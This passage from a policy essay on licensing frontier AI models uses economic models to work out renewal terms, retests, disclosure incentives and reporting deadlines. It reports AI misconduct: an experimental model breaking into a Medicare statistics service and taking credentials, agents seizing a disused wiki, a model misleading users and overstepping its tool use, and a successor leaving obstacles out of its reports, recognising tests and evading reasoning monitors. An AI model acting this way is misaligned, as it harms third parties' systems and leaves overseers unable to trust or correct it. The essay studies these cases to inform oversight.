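These results suggest that each authorisation should last only as long as the evidence supports, but that the regulator should fix the renewal rule for much longer, including what it will do after good news. For the running case, with a 5% chance of change each quarter, the rule might look like this.

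| What happens | What the regulator has promised |
|---|---|
| Clean evaluation of the current version | Renewal for one quarter at the same stage |
| One flag | Suspension of outside use, and two prompt retests. Two clean results restore the authorisation |
| A record of few harmful changes | A longer term, calculated with the published formula |
| The developer reveals a cheaper way to meet a standard | No harder standard for that developer on this ground for four terms |
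| New evidence of danger from any source | Nothing. The regulator can tighten the terms at once |

Promising retests protects safe models from bad luck. Each review flags 10% of safe models, so without retests a model that stayed safe all year would have only a 73% chance of getting through three reviews. With retests, the chance rises to 94%, provided the tests are independent. However, a dangerous model's chance of getting through a single review also rises, from 20% to 23%.

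Both retests are necessary. If a model had a 7.3% probability of being dangerous at the start of the quarter and then failed its evaluation, that probability rises to 39%. One clean retest lowers it to 12.3%, which is still above break-even, and a second lowers it to 3.0%. If the regulator had not fixed the number of retests in advance, the developer and its customers would press it to stop after the first.

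The regulator's promise about good news should cover only what the developer reveals about its costs. If the same report shows that the model can do something dangerous, the regulator must be free to act on it. The regulator should also commit in advance to the claim being tested and the pass mark, but not to the test questions.

Some of the regulator's decisions, such as the speed limit described earlier, need no promise. Promises matter most where the developer has to spend money or give up information before the regulator decides, so the next administration should be unable to withdraw those. Laffont and Tirole say the simplest reason regulators lack commitment is that one administration cannot bind the next. A guideline that a new minister could withdraw in a week would do little to persuade a developer to build a three-year monitoring system.

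## Deal with what the developer learns between renewals

Under any renewal rule, the regulator can act only on the evidence it receives. Between renewals, the developer sees usage logs, internal tests and near-misses that the regulator does not, and chooses whether to mention them.

In the running case, a model that has passed its evaluation is dangerous with probability 2.4%. Suppose that staff at the developer then catch the model trying to get round an access control. If a dangerous model does this in 30% of quarters and a safe one in 2%, the developer's estimate of the probability of danger rises to 27%. The regulator, which does not know about the incident, stays at 2.4%. It expects another quarter of full release to be worth 7.3, but with the developer's evidence it would expect a loss of about 20. A developer that pays for little of the harm may prefer not to report the incident.

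A fast track cannot get the developer to disclose this information, because the developer chooses its track before the near-miss happens. A developer that chose honestly in January may have a near-miss to hide by March. The rules therefore have to give it a reason to be honest at every date.

### Contracts for people who are still learning

*On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) traces the study of this problem to Baron and Besanko's 1984 work on regulating a monopoly and to Courty and Li (2000). Courty and Li consider customers who sign a contract before they know how much they will want the product, as airline passengers do when they book early. The seller does best by offering these customers a choice of refund terms.

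A regulator could do the same with its application fee. Suppose one developer is sure that release will be worth 20. Another will learn after a month of internal use whether release is worth 36 or, with equal probability, only 4 because of a flaw it would have to pay for. The regulator offers a fee of 8 with no refund or a fee of 10 with a full refund on withdrawal. The first developer chooses the lower fee. The second chooses the refundable fee because it expects to make 13 that way and 12 with the other. If it then finds the flaw, it withdraws the model from the process before public release, because the refund of 10 is worth more than the release.

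*Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers* (Battaglini, 2005) studies a customer whose demand switches between high and low. If demand never changed, the seller would always sell low-demand customers less than the efficient amount, to stop high-demand customers from posing as low-demand ones to get a lower price. When demand can switch, the seller permanently drops this restriction once a customer reports high demand, and gradually relaxes it for a customer that keeps reporting low demand.

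A regulator might similarly allow a smaller release for developers that say they can afford only basic safeguards, so that developers that could add good safeguards cheaply have less reason to say the same. Battaglini's result suggests that the regulator should relax this restriction as the developer's original claim becomes out of date.

Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) extend the theory to private information that can take many values and change in many ways. They measure how much today's private information says about later dates with the impulse response. This is the change in a later value caused by a small change in today's, with all the news in between held the same. Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards, θ, follows the rule

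θ<sub>t</sub> = 0.8θ<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

where ε<sub>t</sub> is the news that arrives in quarter t. The 0.8 is the persistence. A developer that starts one point ahead keeps an advantage of 0.8 in the second quarter, 0.64 in the third and 0.51 in the fourth.

Safeguards that switch between working and failed give the same numbers. If safeguards that work this quarter have a 90% chance of working next quarter, and failed ones have a 10% chance, the gap between those chances is 0.8. After two quarters the chances are 82% and 18%, a gap of 0.64, and after three they are 76% and 24%, a gap of 0.51.

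The impulse response also determines how much profit, which economists call an information rent, the regulator must leave the developer in return for revealing what it knows at the start. Suppose the developer's initial advantage is worth 1 a quarter. If the advantage were permanent, the developer could demand up to 4 over the year for revealing it. With persistence of 0.8, it can demand only 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 2.95. The developer earns no extra rent from later news, because nobody knows that news when the contract begins and the regulator can charge for its expected value in the opening fee.

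But the developer must still want to report the news when it arrives. Zhang and Zhu show that the regulator can check this one date at a time. If a developer can never gain by lying once and then returning to the truth, it can't gain from any finite series of lies either. In their model, the developer may also leave at any date, so the contract can include a payment that depends only on when it leaves, either a charge to discourage leaving early or a reward to encourage it.

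A developer that lies may also act differently afterwards. For example, it might hide a near-miss and then switch off the monitor that caught it. *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Tian, 2026) extends Pavan, Segal and Toikka's framework to hidden actions like this, and finds that a test of honesty must account for the agent being free to choose different actions after a lie.

All these results rely on payments between the parties and on a principal that can commit to the whole contract at the start. A regulator can charge fees, but few legislatures would let it pay a company to withdraw a dangerous model.

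### Rewards other than money

Without payments, the regulator can still offer future decisions that the developer cares about. In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) study a principal that repeatedly decides whether to give an agent something the agent always wants but values more at some times than at others. The best rule gives the agent a "quantified entitlement", a number of units it may claim in a row.

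For example, a developer might ask for priority review of an update. Priority is worth 5 to the developer if the update is urgent and 1 if it is routine, and it takes regulator staff time worth 3. If nothing limits these requests, the developer will call every update urgent. Suppose instead that it has one priority review to use over two quarters, and a 30% chance of losing the review before the second quarter if it is unused. If the next update is equally likely to be urgent or routine, saving the review is worth 0.7 × (5 + 1)/2 = 2.1 on average. Using it on a routine update now is worth only 1, so a developer with a routine update will wait its turn.

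High persistence undermines this rule. If a routine quarter is followed by an urgent one only 10% of the time, saving the review is worth 0.98, so the developer uses it immediately on a routine update. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, also finds that persistence hurts.

Efficiency also falls over time in Guo and Hörner's model, whereas in Battaglini's model, which allows payments, distortions fade. A developer that has had several urgent updates may have no priority reviews left for the next one, while another with many left can use them on trivial changes.

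*Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) describes a general method in which the planner tracks the future value it has promised each agent. Each decision must leave the planner with promises it can keep, whatever the agents report next. For instance, a regulator that had promised a developer 6 in future profit for its cooperation could not keep that promise with a model that could earn only 5 more.

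A regulator has three main things to vary.

| | After a prompt report | After concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Restrict the affected function, and restore it after a successful repair | Restrict the model more widely until someone outside the company has checked it |
| Term | Keep the normal term for the developer's other models | Put all the developer's models on the shortest term |
| Inspections | Check the repair, then return to the usual frequency | Inspect more often, including areas with no known problem |

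Scope is the most flexible of these. Shajari notes that a change in authority can narrow it in some respects and widen it in others. If a developer reports that its model misbehaves online, the regulator could remove the model's internet access while letting more people use it offline. But the regulator should allow the wider offline use only if the evidence supports it, not as a reward for reporting the online problem.

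The developer can also use information as a reward. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies an agent that wants a principal to delay a decision, such as a manufacturer facing a product recall. The agent does best by promising to reveal everything after a delay. If it cannot commit to this promise, the principal believes it only when their interests are close. Otherwise, the agent releases information gradually.

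In the running case, suppose a complaint raises the probability of danger to 12% with nine months left. The developer asks the regulator to leave the model in use for a month, after which an internal test will show for certain whether it is dangerous. The extra month would lose 1.1 on average, but the test result would be worth 23.5, because the regulator could then keep a safe model in use for the other eight months. If the only alternative is to suspend the model and learn nothing, the regulator should accept. A regulator that can suspend the model and still demand the result would get the same 23.5 without the loss, so it should agree to wait only when the evidence requires continued use.

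### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer finds a flaw when it still has 30 in profit to earn under its authorisation. If it conceals the flaw, it has a 40% chance of being caught, in which case it loses the 30 and pays a penalty, F. Concealment therefore costs 0.4 × (30 + F) on average, or 12 if there is no penalty.

If disclosure brings a four-month suspension costing 10, the developer will disclose even if F is zero. If disclosure ends the authorisation, it costs the full 30, and F must be at least 45. More generally, if disclosure costs D, the chance of discovery is q and the remaining profit is V, the developer will disclose when

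F ≥ D/q − V

The table gives the smallest penalty that works when V is 30.

| Chance of discovery | Disclosure costs 10 | Disclosure costs 20 | Disclosure ends the authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 70 | 120 |
| 10% | 70 | 170 | 270 |

The largest of these penalties is nine years of profit, so a regulator that rarely discovers concealment cannot make up for it with fines. It would do better to raise the chance of discovery by inspecting developers and protecting employees who report concealment. As part of the penalty, it can also shorten the authorisation terms of all the developer's other models, which could cost a large developer more than any fine a court would approve.

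A slow regulator can also discourage disclosure. If the developer had to wait another two months for a retest, the suspension would cost 15 instead of 10, and concealment, at an average cost of 12, would be cheaper. The previous section's promise of prompt retests therefore also makes honest reports more likely.

A rule that works in January may fail by April. After one quarter the developer has 22.5 of profit left, so concealment without a penalty costs it only 9, while a four-month suspension still costs 10. The penalty F must therefore be at least 2.5. This minimum rises to 10 after two quarters and to 15 with four months left, when a suspension would use up all the remaining time. It then falls, because a suspension cannot cost more than the profit that is left. A penalty of 15 would be enough all year, provided the regulator could collect it after the authorisation had ended.

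### Leniency and the risk it leaves

A lighter response to disclosure leads developers to reveal more flaws, but it also puts some risky models back into use. Suppose that half of the models with a newly found flaw are dangerous until the developer repairs them, and that any concealment that is discovered is discovered immediately. The table shows the average value to society of the remaining year for each flawed model. In one column, 5% of models are still dangerous after repair, and in the other, 15% are.

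| Response to disclosure | What the developer does | 5% still dangerous | 15% still dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the authorisation, with no penalty for concealment | Conceals the flaw | −108 | −108 |
| Four-month suspension for repair, with no penalty for concealment | Discloses | 12 | −17 |
| End the authorisation, with a penalty of at least 45 for concealment | Discloses | 0 | 0 |

Ending the authorisation without a penalty is the worst policy, because 60% of the flawed models stay in use without repair. Suspension is best when repairs work well. When repairs leave a 15% chance of danger, above the break-even probability of 9.1%, the regulator should end the authorisation. But it will hear about the flaw only if it can impose the penalty. If it can't, suspension is still far better than not hearing about the flaw.

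Leniency also gives developers less reason to prevent flaws. Safety work that costs 2 and makes a flaw 10 percentage points less likely would save the developer 3 if a flaw ended its authorisation, but only 1 if it led to a suspension. The regulator could add a charge for each disclosed flaw, but with no penalty for concealment, a charge above 2 would make it cheaper for the developer to hide the flaw.

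The regulator should therefore promise leniency in punishment, but not in judging whether a model is safe to release. A developer that reports a flaw promptly would pay no fine for having it and would get a quick retest. The model would still be suspended until the evidence supported release, and some models would never return. Developers would then have most reason to hide the flaws they think they cannot repair, so the penalty for concealment has to be large enough to deter them from hiding even those.

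### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to the company's account, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

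Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team found it when reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

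Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach of a government health portal. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company has learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government's own systems had missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would look into why.

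The first report was still inaccurate after the extra month of checking. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister eight days later. But in its public statement of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The case differs from the disclosure problem above, because OpenAI had no authorisation to lose and it did come forward. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also been slow, reporting similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI has since shown that it can act faster. It told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

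Disclosure also carried legal risk. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce would consider whether the breach was a crime. The government has good reason to investigate, but if a company that reports a breach faces the same punishment as one caught hiding it, the next company will have less reason to report one. Any penalty should therefore distinguish between the breach and the delay in reporting it.

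### Waiting for a fix, and not looking

A developer that intends to report a flaw may still want to repair it first to avoid the suspension. Suppose the repair takes a month, with a 5% chance that the flaw is discovered in that time. If there is no penalty for concealment, the developer loses 1.5 on average by waiting and 10 by reporting at once. The regulator would have to set F at 170 to prevent the delay with the concealment penalty alone.

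A separate penalty for late reports works much better, as long as the developer's records show when its staff first knew. If a late report always led to a penalty of about 9, the developer would have no reason to wait. But if the penalty were above 12 and there were no further penalty for concealment, a developer that had already missed the deadline would be better off never reporting than reporting late.

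Deadlines that start when the developer finds a problem also give it a reason not to look for one. Tian argues more generally that disclosure changes the return to acquiring information. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw. If the developer doesn't search for it, the developer's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × 30 = 2.4. If it searches and reports what it finds, its expected loss from suspension is 2, plus the cost of the search, so it will search only if the search costs less than 0.4.

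Searches can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, which covered about 50 petabytes of data. In the example, if a search cost 1, the regulator would need a penalty of 7.5 for flaws that other people found first, whether or not the developer knew about them. That penalty would also fall on developers that had searched carefully but missed the flaw. The regulator could avoid this by making specified searches a condition of authorisation and checking that the developer carries them out.

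### What to report, how soon and who signs

In September, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Employees can flag a case, which safety staff investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no fixed deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been on the complex track. The rules cover publication, so OpenAI could warn a victim sooner, but a regulator should not leave that decision to the company.

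The duty to report should not depend on whether anyone was harmed. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode does not clearly fit either category.

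The fact that an incident has happened before is also a poor reason to leave it out. In the running case, the probability that the model is dangerous is 2.4% after a clean evaluation. A single observation would raise it to break-even if it were about four times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Three independent near-misses, each only twice as probable from a dangerous model, would together raise it to 16.5%, which is past break-even. A developer that judged each near-miss separately might report none of them, because each falls short of break-even on its own.

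The authorisation could therefore require the developer to give urgent notice whenever a model acts without permission on a system the developer does not own, or whenever a finding might have changed the result of the last evaluation. The developer would record weaker signs in a log that the regulator and embedded evaluators could read at any time. The table sets out a possible timetable.

| Deadline | What the developer must send | Who signs |
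|---|---|---|
| 48 hours after an employee first flags the event | A short notice to the regulator and any affected organisation, with what is known, what is not and whether the activity has stopped | The incident manager on duty |
| Six business days | A written account with the relevant logs and the steps taken so far | A named safety executive |
| Every two weeks until the case is closed | New findings, with corrections to earlier reports clearly marked | The same executive |
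| Each renewal | The full log, the searches carried out, open investigations and flags that staff closed without action | The safety executive and the chief executive |

The first deadline starts when the employee raises the flag, because a company can keep an investigation open for as long as it likes. If this deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, at least 27 days earlier than it did. The notice should go to a contact named in the authorisation. OpenAI's email went unnoticed in the public mailbox for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

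A rule for the first notice would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent staff review. A regulator can test such a claim by having embedded evaluators stage a harmless breach and time how long the company takes to log it.

Small incidents also need a reporting deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had often waited until it could report several cases together. With a shared log, developers could still publish in batches without keeping the regulator waiting.

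The executives should confirm that the log contains every flag raised by staff, that the company has carried out the required searches and that they know of no other reportable event. They should not have to state that the model has no flaws, because nobody can honestly sign that about a frontier model. The safety executive needs the authority to halt a training run or a release, because otherwise the person signing could only pass a problem on to someone else. The chief executive also signs at renewal, so that neither can later say the other was responsible.

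These signatures make concealment easier to prove, because the regulator can compare a signed statement with the company's own records instead of having to show that the company knew about a flaw and decided to hide it. Employees must be able to add to the log directly, without a manager's approval. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff to report possible misconduct even when they are unsure it qualifies, and the same instruction would suit near-misses.

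## Suspend, withdraw or let an authorisation lapse

When a developer reports a flaw or a model fails an evaluation, the regulator has to decide what to do. It can suspend all outside use, move the model back to an earlier stage, withdraw the authorisation permanently or let it lapse. The table sets out what each choice should require.

| | What happens | Evidence needed | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
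| Suspension | Outside use stops until retests are complete, by a fixed date | One flag, or a credible report of serious danger | The regulator shows a reason for concern, and the developer then has to pass the retests |
| Reduction | The model returns to an earlier stage or loses a function | Evidence about a particular group of users or function | The regulator shows why it is removing that part, and the developer shows that a repair works |
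| Withdrawal | Permission ends before the term does, and the developer must apply again | Failed retests, a failed repair or concealment | The regulator proves its case, because it is ending a permission it promised |
| Lapse | Permission ends on its expiry date | None | The developer has to show that the model deserves renewal |

The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. In the running case, a model that fails its first evaluation has a 47% probability of being dangerous. A court would leave it in use if the test were whether the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, even though another quarter at full release has an expected loss of 41.8. The legal test should instead be whether the expected harm of continued use exceeds the expected benefit. In the running case, it does whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 9.1%.

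A lapse avoids this argument, but it can also stop a safe model because paperwork is late. If a model has a 2.4% probability of being dangerous and its authorisation lapses for a month, society loses an expected 2.4. The regulator should be able to restore a permission that lapsed this way quickly, and should not count the lapse as evidence of danger. If the regulator is late, the statute determines whether the model may stay in use.

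### Retest before withdrawing

Of the models with one flag, 53% are safe, so a regulator that withdrew them all would lose many safe models. If it instead retests them and requires two clean results, 81% of the safe models and only 4% of the dangerous ones return to use. With nine months left and retests that take a month, retesting is worth 6.4 per flagged model, before the cost of the tests.

Under the expected-value rule, two clean retests restore full release. The first lowers the probability of danger from 47% to 16.5%, at which a quarter of full release would still lose 8.1. The second lowers it to 4.2%, at which a quarter of full release is worth 5.4. The 5% cap takes longer to satisfy because it limits the share of dangerous models that pass, not the probability that this one is dangerous. It requires a score of 20, and a flag followed by two clean results scores only 2.5, so the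 model needs four clean results in total.

These figures hold only if the retests detect dangerous models as reliably as the first evaluation. But a developer will usually try to repair the model before retesting, and the repair may train away the behaviour that the evaluation caught while leaving its cause in place. If this means the retests catch only 40% of dangerous models, the probability that the model is dangerous after two clean results is 28%.

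The regulator can check for this problem by running the same new tests on the original version. If the original also passes, the new tests may be unable to detect the fault, or the first flag may have been a false alarm. Either way, the repaired version's clean results are not evidence that the repair worked.

### Why moving back a stage can be better than switching off

If the only downside of switching a model off is losing its benefits, suspension is the best response to a flag in the running case, because even limited release would lose 4.2 a quarter. But suspension also disrupts the work of anyone who relies on the model.

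Suppose the retests take a month and a suspension would disrupt users, causing a one-off loss of 5. Of this, 4 would fall on a few hospitals that account for a tenth of the model's use. If the regulator suspended access for everyone except the hospitals, the loss would be only 1. The table adds the loss from disruption to the expected loss from a month of continued use.

| Response during the retests | Expected cost after one flag | Expected cost if a dangerous model did ten times the harm |
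|---|---|---|
| Continue full release | 13.9 | 155.1 |
| Let only the hospitals keep access | 2.4 | 16.5 |
| Suspend all outside use | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Moving back is best at the original level of harm because it removes nine tenths of the danger with a fifth of the disruption. If the harm were ten times greater, the danger remaining at the hospitals would outweigh the disruption to them, so the regulator should suspend the model completely.

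Moving a model back to an earlier stage works better when it removes the users who are most likely to cause harm. Suppose vetted partners receive a tenth of the full benefit but account for only a fiftieth of the harm, because the main danger is misuse by strangers. If disruption causes no loss, partners should then have access whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is below 33%. A model with one flag, at 47%, would be suspended. It would return to partners after one clean retest and to everyone after two.

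Limiting access to vetted partners does not work if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A model that breaks into other systems when it gets stuck can do so just as easily when a vetted partner is using it. In that case the regulator should restrict what the model can reach, for example by cutting off its internet access.

### Approval, withdrawal or liability

Some critics of prior approval would rather let developers release models first, then order bad ones withdrawn or make developers pay for the harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares these approaches with approval before use.

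In this model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm first pays for tests, whose results are public, and then either launches the product or gives up. After a launch, people keep learning about the product at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, because customers cannot react to the evidence. Without regulation, the firm would launch the product immediately and never withdraw it.

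If one planner made every decision in society's interest, it would use three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. It would launch the product if the probability was above the highest threshold, withdraw it below the middle one and stop testing below the lowest. A product already on sale can therefore stay on sale with evidence too weak to justify launching it. One reason is that withdrawal is final in this model, so the planner loses any chance of learning later that the product was good. A regulator that can suspend an AI model and test it elsewhere has less reason to leave it in use on weak evidence.

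**Liability** gives the ideal result if the firm receives the whole benefit of a good product and pays for all the harm of a bad one. It works less well when others share the benefit. The developer in the running case earns 7.5 of the 10 that a safe model is worth each quarter. If it also bore the full loss of 100 from a dangerous model, it would break even at a 7.0% probability of danger and withdraw some models that society would want to keep. Reducing its loss to 75 would return the break-even probability to 9.1%. But test results would then be worth only three quarters as much to the developer as to society, so it would abandon some models too early and launch others on too little evidence.

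A developer that is ordered to make a **withdrawal** keeps the income it earned before the order. Henry and colleagues find that a firm will therefore test more than it would under a liability rule that led it to withdraw at the same point. On its own, withdrawal best suits AI models whose harms appear early and stop when use stops, and it works poorly for models whose weights have been published.

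In this model, authorisation lets the regulator control both launch and withdrawal, while the firm still decides when to give up testing. It works better than liability when a good product greatly benefits people other than the firm, because liability would discourage the firm from developing it.

A regulator that can use approval, withdrawal and liability should choose the mix according to how much of the benefit the firm keeps. If the firm keeps most of it, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds and add some liability, because otherwise the firm will spend too long trying to get weak products approved. If most of the benefit goes to others, the regulator should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient. In the running case, a model that has passed one evaluation is worth 7.5 a quarter to the developer and 7.3 to society, so the developer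 has about the right incentive to test. A developer that earned only 4 would stop testing too soon.

The same reasoning applies to whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that it protected makers of medical devices, and in 2009 that it did not protect makers of medicines. Henry and colleagues support this protection only for products with large benefits to others, and they assume in their model that the regulator sees all the test results. A frontier developer may know about near-misses it has not reported, so the regulator should not protect it from claims arising from what it concealed.

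### What conditional approval of medicines shows

Medicines regulators have decades of experience with permissions that depend on later evidence. The European Union can give a medicine a conditional authorisation when patients lack a good treatment and the evidence is promising but incomplete. The authorisation lasts one year each time, and the company must apply to renew it while it finishes the studies it promised.

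In 2017, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses these applications, reviewed the scheme's first ten years. It counted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven of these had become ordinary authorisations, after an average of about four years. Companies had given up two for commercial reasons, and the authorities had not suspended or revoked any.

Renewals can keep a short authorisation in force for years. Translarna, a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a one-year conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023, after a further trial had failed to confirm that it worked, the EMA's expert committee recommended against renewal. Patients and their families objected, and the European Commission, which makes the final decision, asked the committee to reconsider. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, 18 months after the committee's first recommendation and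 more than ten years after the original authorisation.

The FDA has a similar scheme, accelerated approval, but approvals under it have no expiry date. The FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs to which the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of these uses (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. The FDA had therefore converted at least 9 without confirmatory evidence that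 patients lived longer or better, often on evidence that the drug delayed the cancer's growth. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years at the start of the period to 3.6 years by the end.

Many confirmatory trials run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials. About a third of them had a trial past its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years.

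The FDA can also be slow to act on a clear result. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug did not work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require companies to have their confirmatory trials under way before approval, and it made companies report on progress every six months. It also replaced the slow withdrawal procedure with a faster one. Most of the approvals in these figures came before the reform, so the figures do not show whether it has worked.

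### Plan for the end before users depend on the model

The European and American records suggest that an expiry date helps only if the regulator is prepared to enforce it. Patients and doctors come to rely on a medicine, and their objections to losing it are strongest when the evidence has turned against it. A regulator of AI should expect similar objections from hospitals that have built a model into their records systems. It should therefore make sure that the next evaluation is already under way when it grants a fixed-term authorisation, as the FDA can now do with drug trials.

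A review may no longer be worth holding if switching a model off becomes expensive enough. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a regulator that learns more about an activity only after it has begun, when undoing it is costly, and works out when the regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision.

Suppose a model in the running case passes its first evaluation and fails the second, with six months left. It has a 16.5% probability of being dangerous, and withdrawing it would avoid an expected loss of 16.3. If withdrawing it caused users a loss of 20, the regulator would leave it in use whatever the second evaluation showed, and could have saved the cost of the test.

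It is better to ensure from the beginning that switching the model off would cause little disruption. The authorisation could require hospitals and other critical users to keep a tested alternative, such as an older model or a manual procedure, and require the developer to help them move their data. If this reduced the disruption of a one-month suspension from 5 to 1, the probability of danger at which suspending the model becomes better than leaving it in full use would fall from 23% to 12%.

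Some users may need an exception when permission ends. After the EU authorisation for the drug Translarna ended, individual countries could still allow its use under national rules. An AI regulator could let a hospital keep using a withdrawn model for a few weeks while it changes systems, but only for tasks that cannot wait and with extra monitoring. The regulator should not offer this exception for a model that might cause a catastrophe.

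Regulators also have milder options. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can remove an approved medicine from sale, but it can also change the label and warnings or require further experiments. An AI regulator could similarly withdraw permission for one use, such as advice on drug doses, and leave the others authorised.

The comparison with medicines has limits. The results of a four-year confirmatory trial still apply to the drug, because the molecule has not changed. Four years after its release, a frontier model will probably be out of use, or so different that the original question no longer matters. An AI regulator therefore needs follow-up tests that take weeks.

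A confirmatory trial also has an agreed endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the drug has worked, such as survival after two years. Regulators and companies can argue about which endpoint to use, but they know how to measure each one. Carpenter and Ezell add that medicines regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. There is no agreed endpoint for confirming that a frontier model is safe, so it is easier to prove that a developer missed a deadline than that its model failed a test.

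### Stop the release but continue development

A regulator can also block a model's release but let the developer keep working on it. OpenAI made this choice for itself in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the cancelled model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at completing complex jobs alone. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued with a task without checking with them, or used outside tools when this could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task becomes hard.

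These faults appeared in an update to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported that the earlier version never went beyond its authorised target in a related test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. That result was a poor guide to how the updated version would behave, which is a good reason for a new version to end an authorisation term early.

OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the version before the final stages of training, for later GPT-6 models. This made cancelling the release less expensive, and OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that wants developers to admit failure has reason to leave them similar options.

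In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra reached the same level of cybersecurity danger as Astra and kept the protections OpenAI had built for that model. OpenAI said Terra was more likely than its own predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations. Cancelling the authorisation of one model in a family need not stop the others, as long as each has its own evidence.

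OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the safety report, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

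GPT-6.2 may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI had an extremely high standard for safety and alignment. If OpenAI had published that standard as a pass mark, outsiders could have checked whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI had lowered it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to release a model soon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was also raising money.

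A regulator that refuses release should also decide what the developer may do with the model internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service. If internal use of a flagged model in the running case had a tenth of the benefit and harm of full release, the expected net loss would be 4.2 a quarter. The developer needs to run the model to find out what went wrong, but it can do so without giving the model internet access or letting it help train other models.

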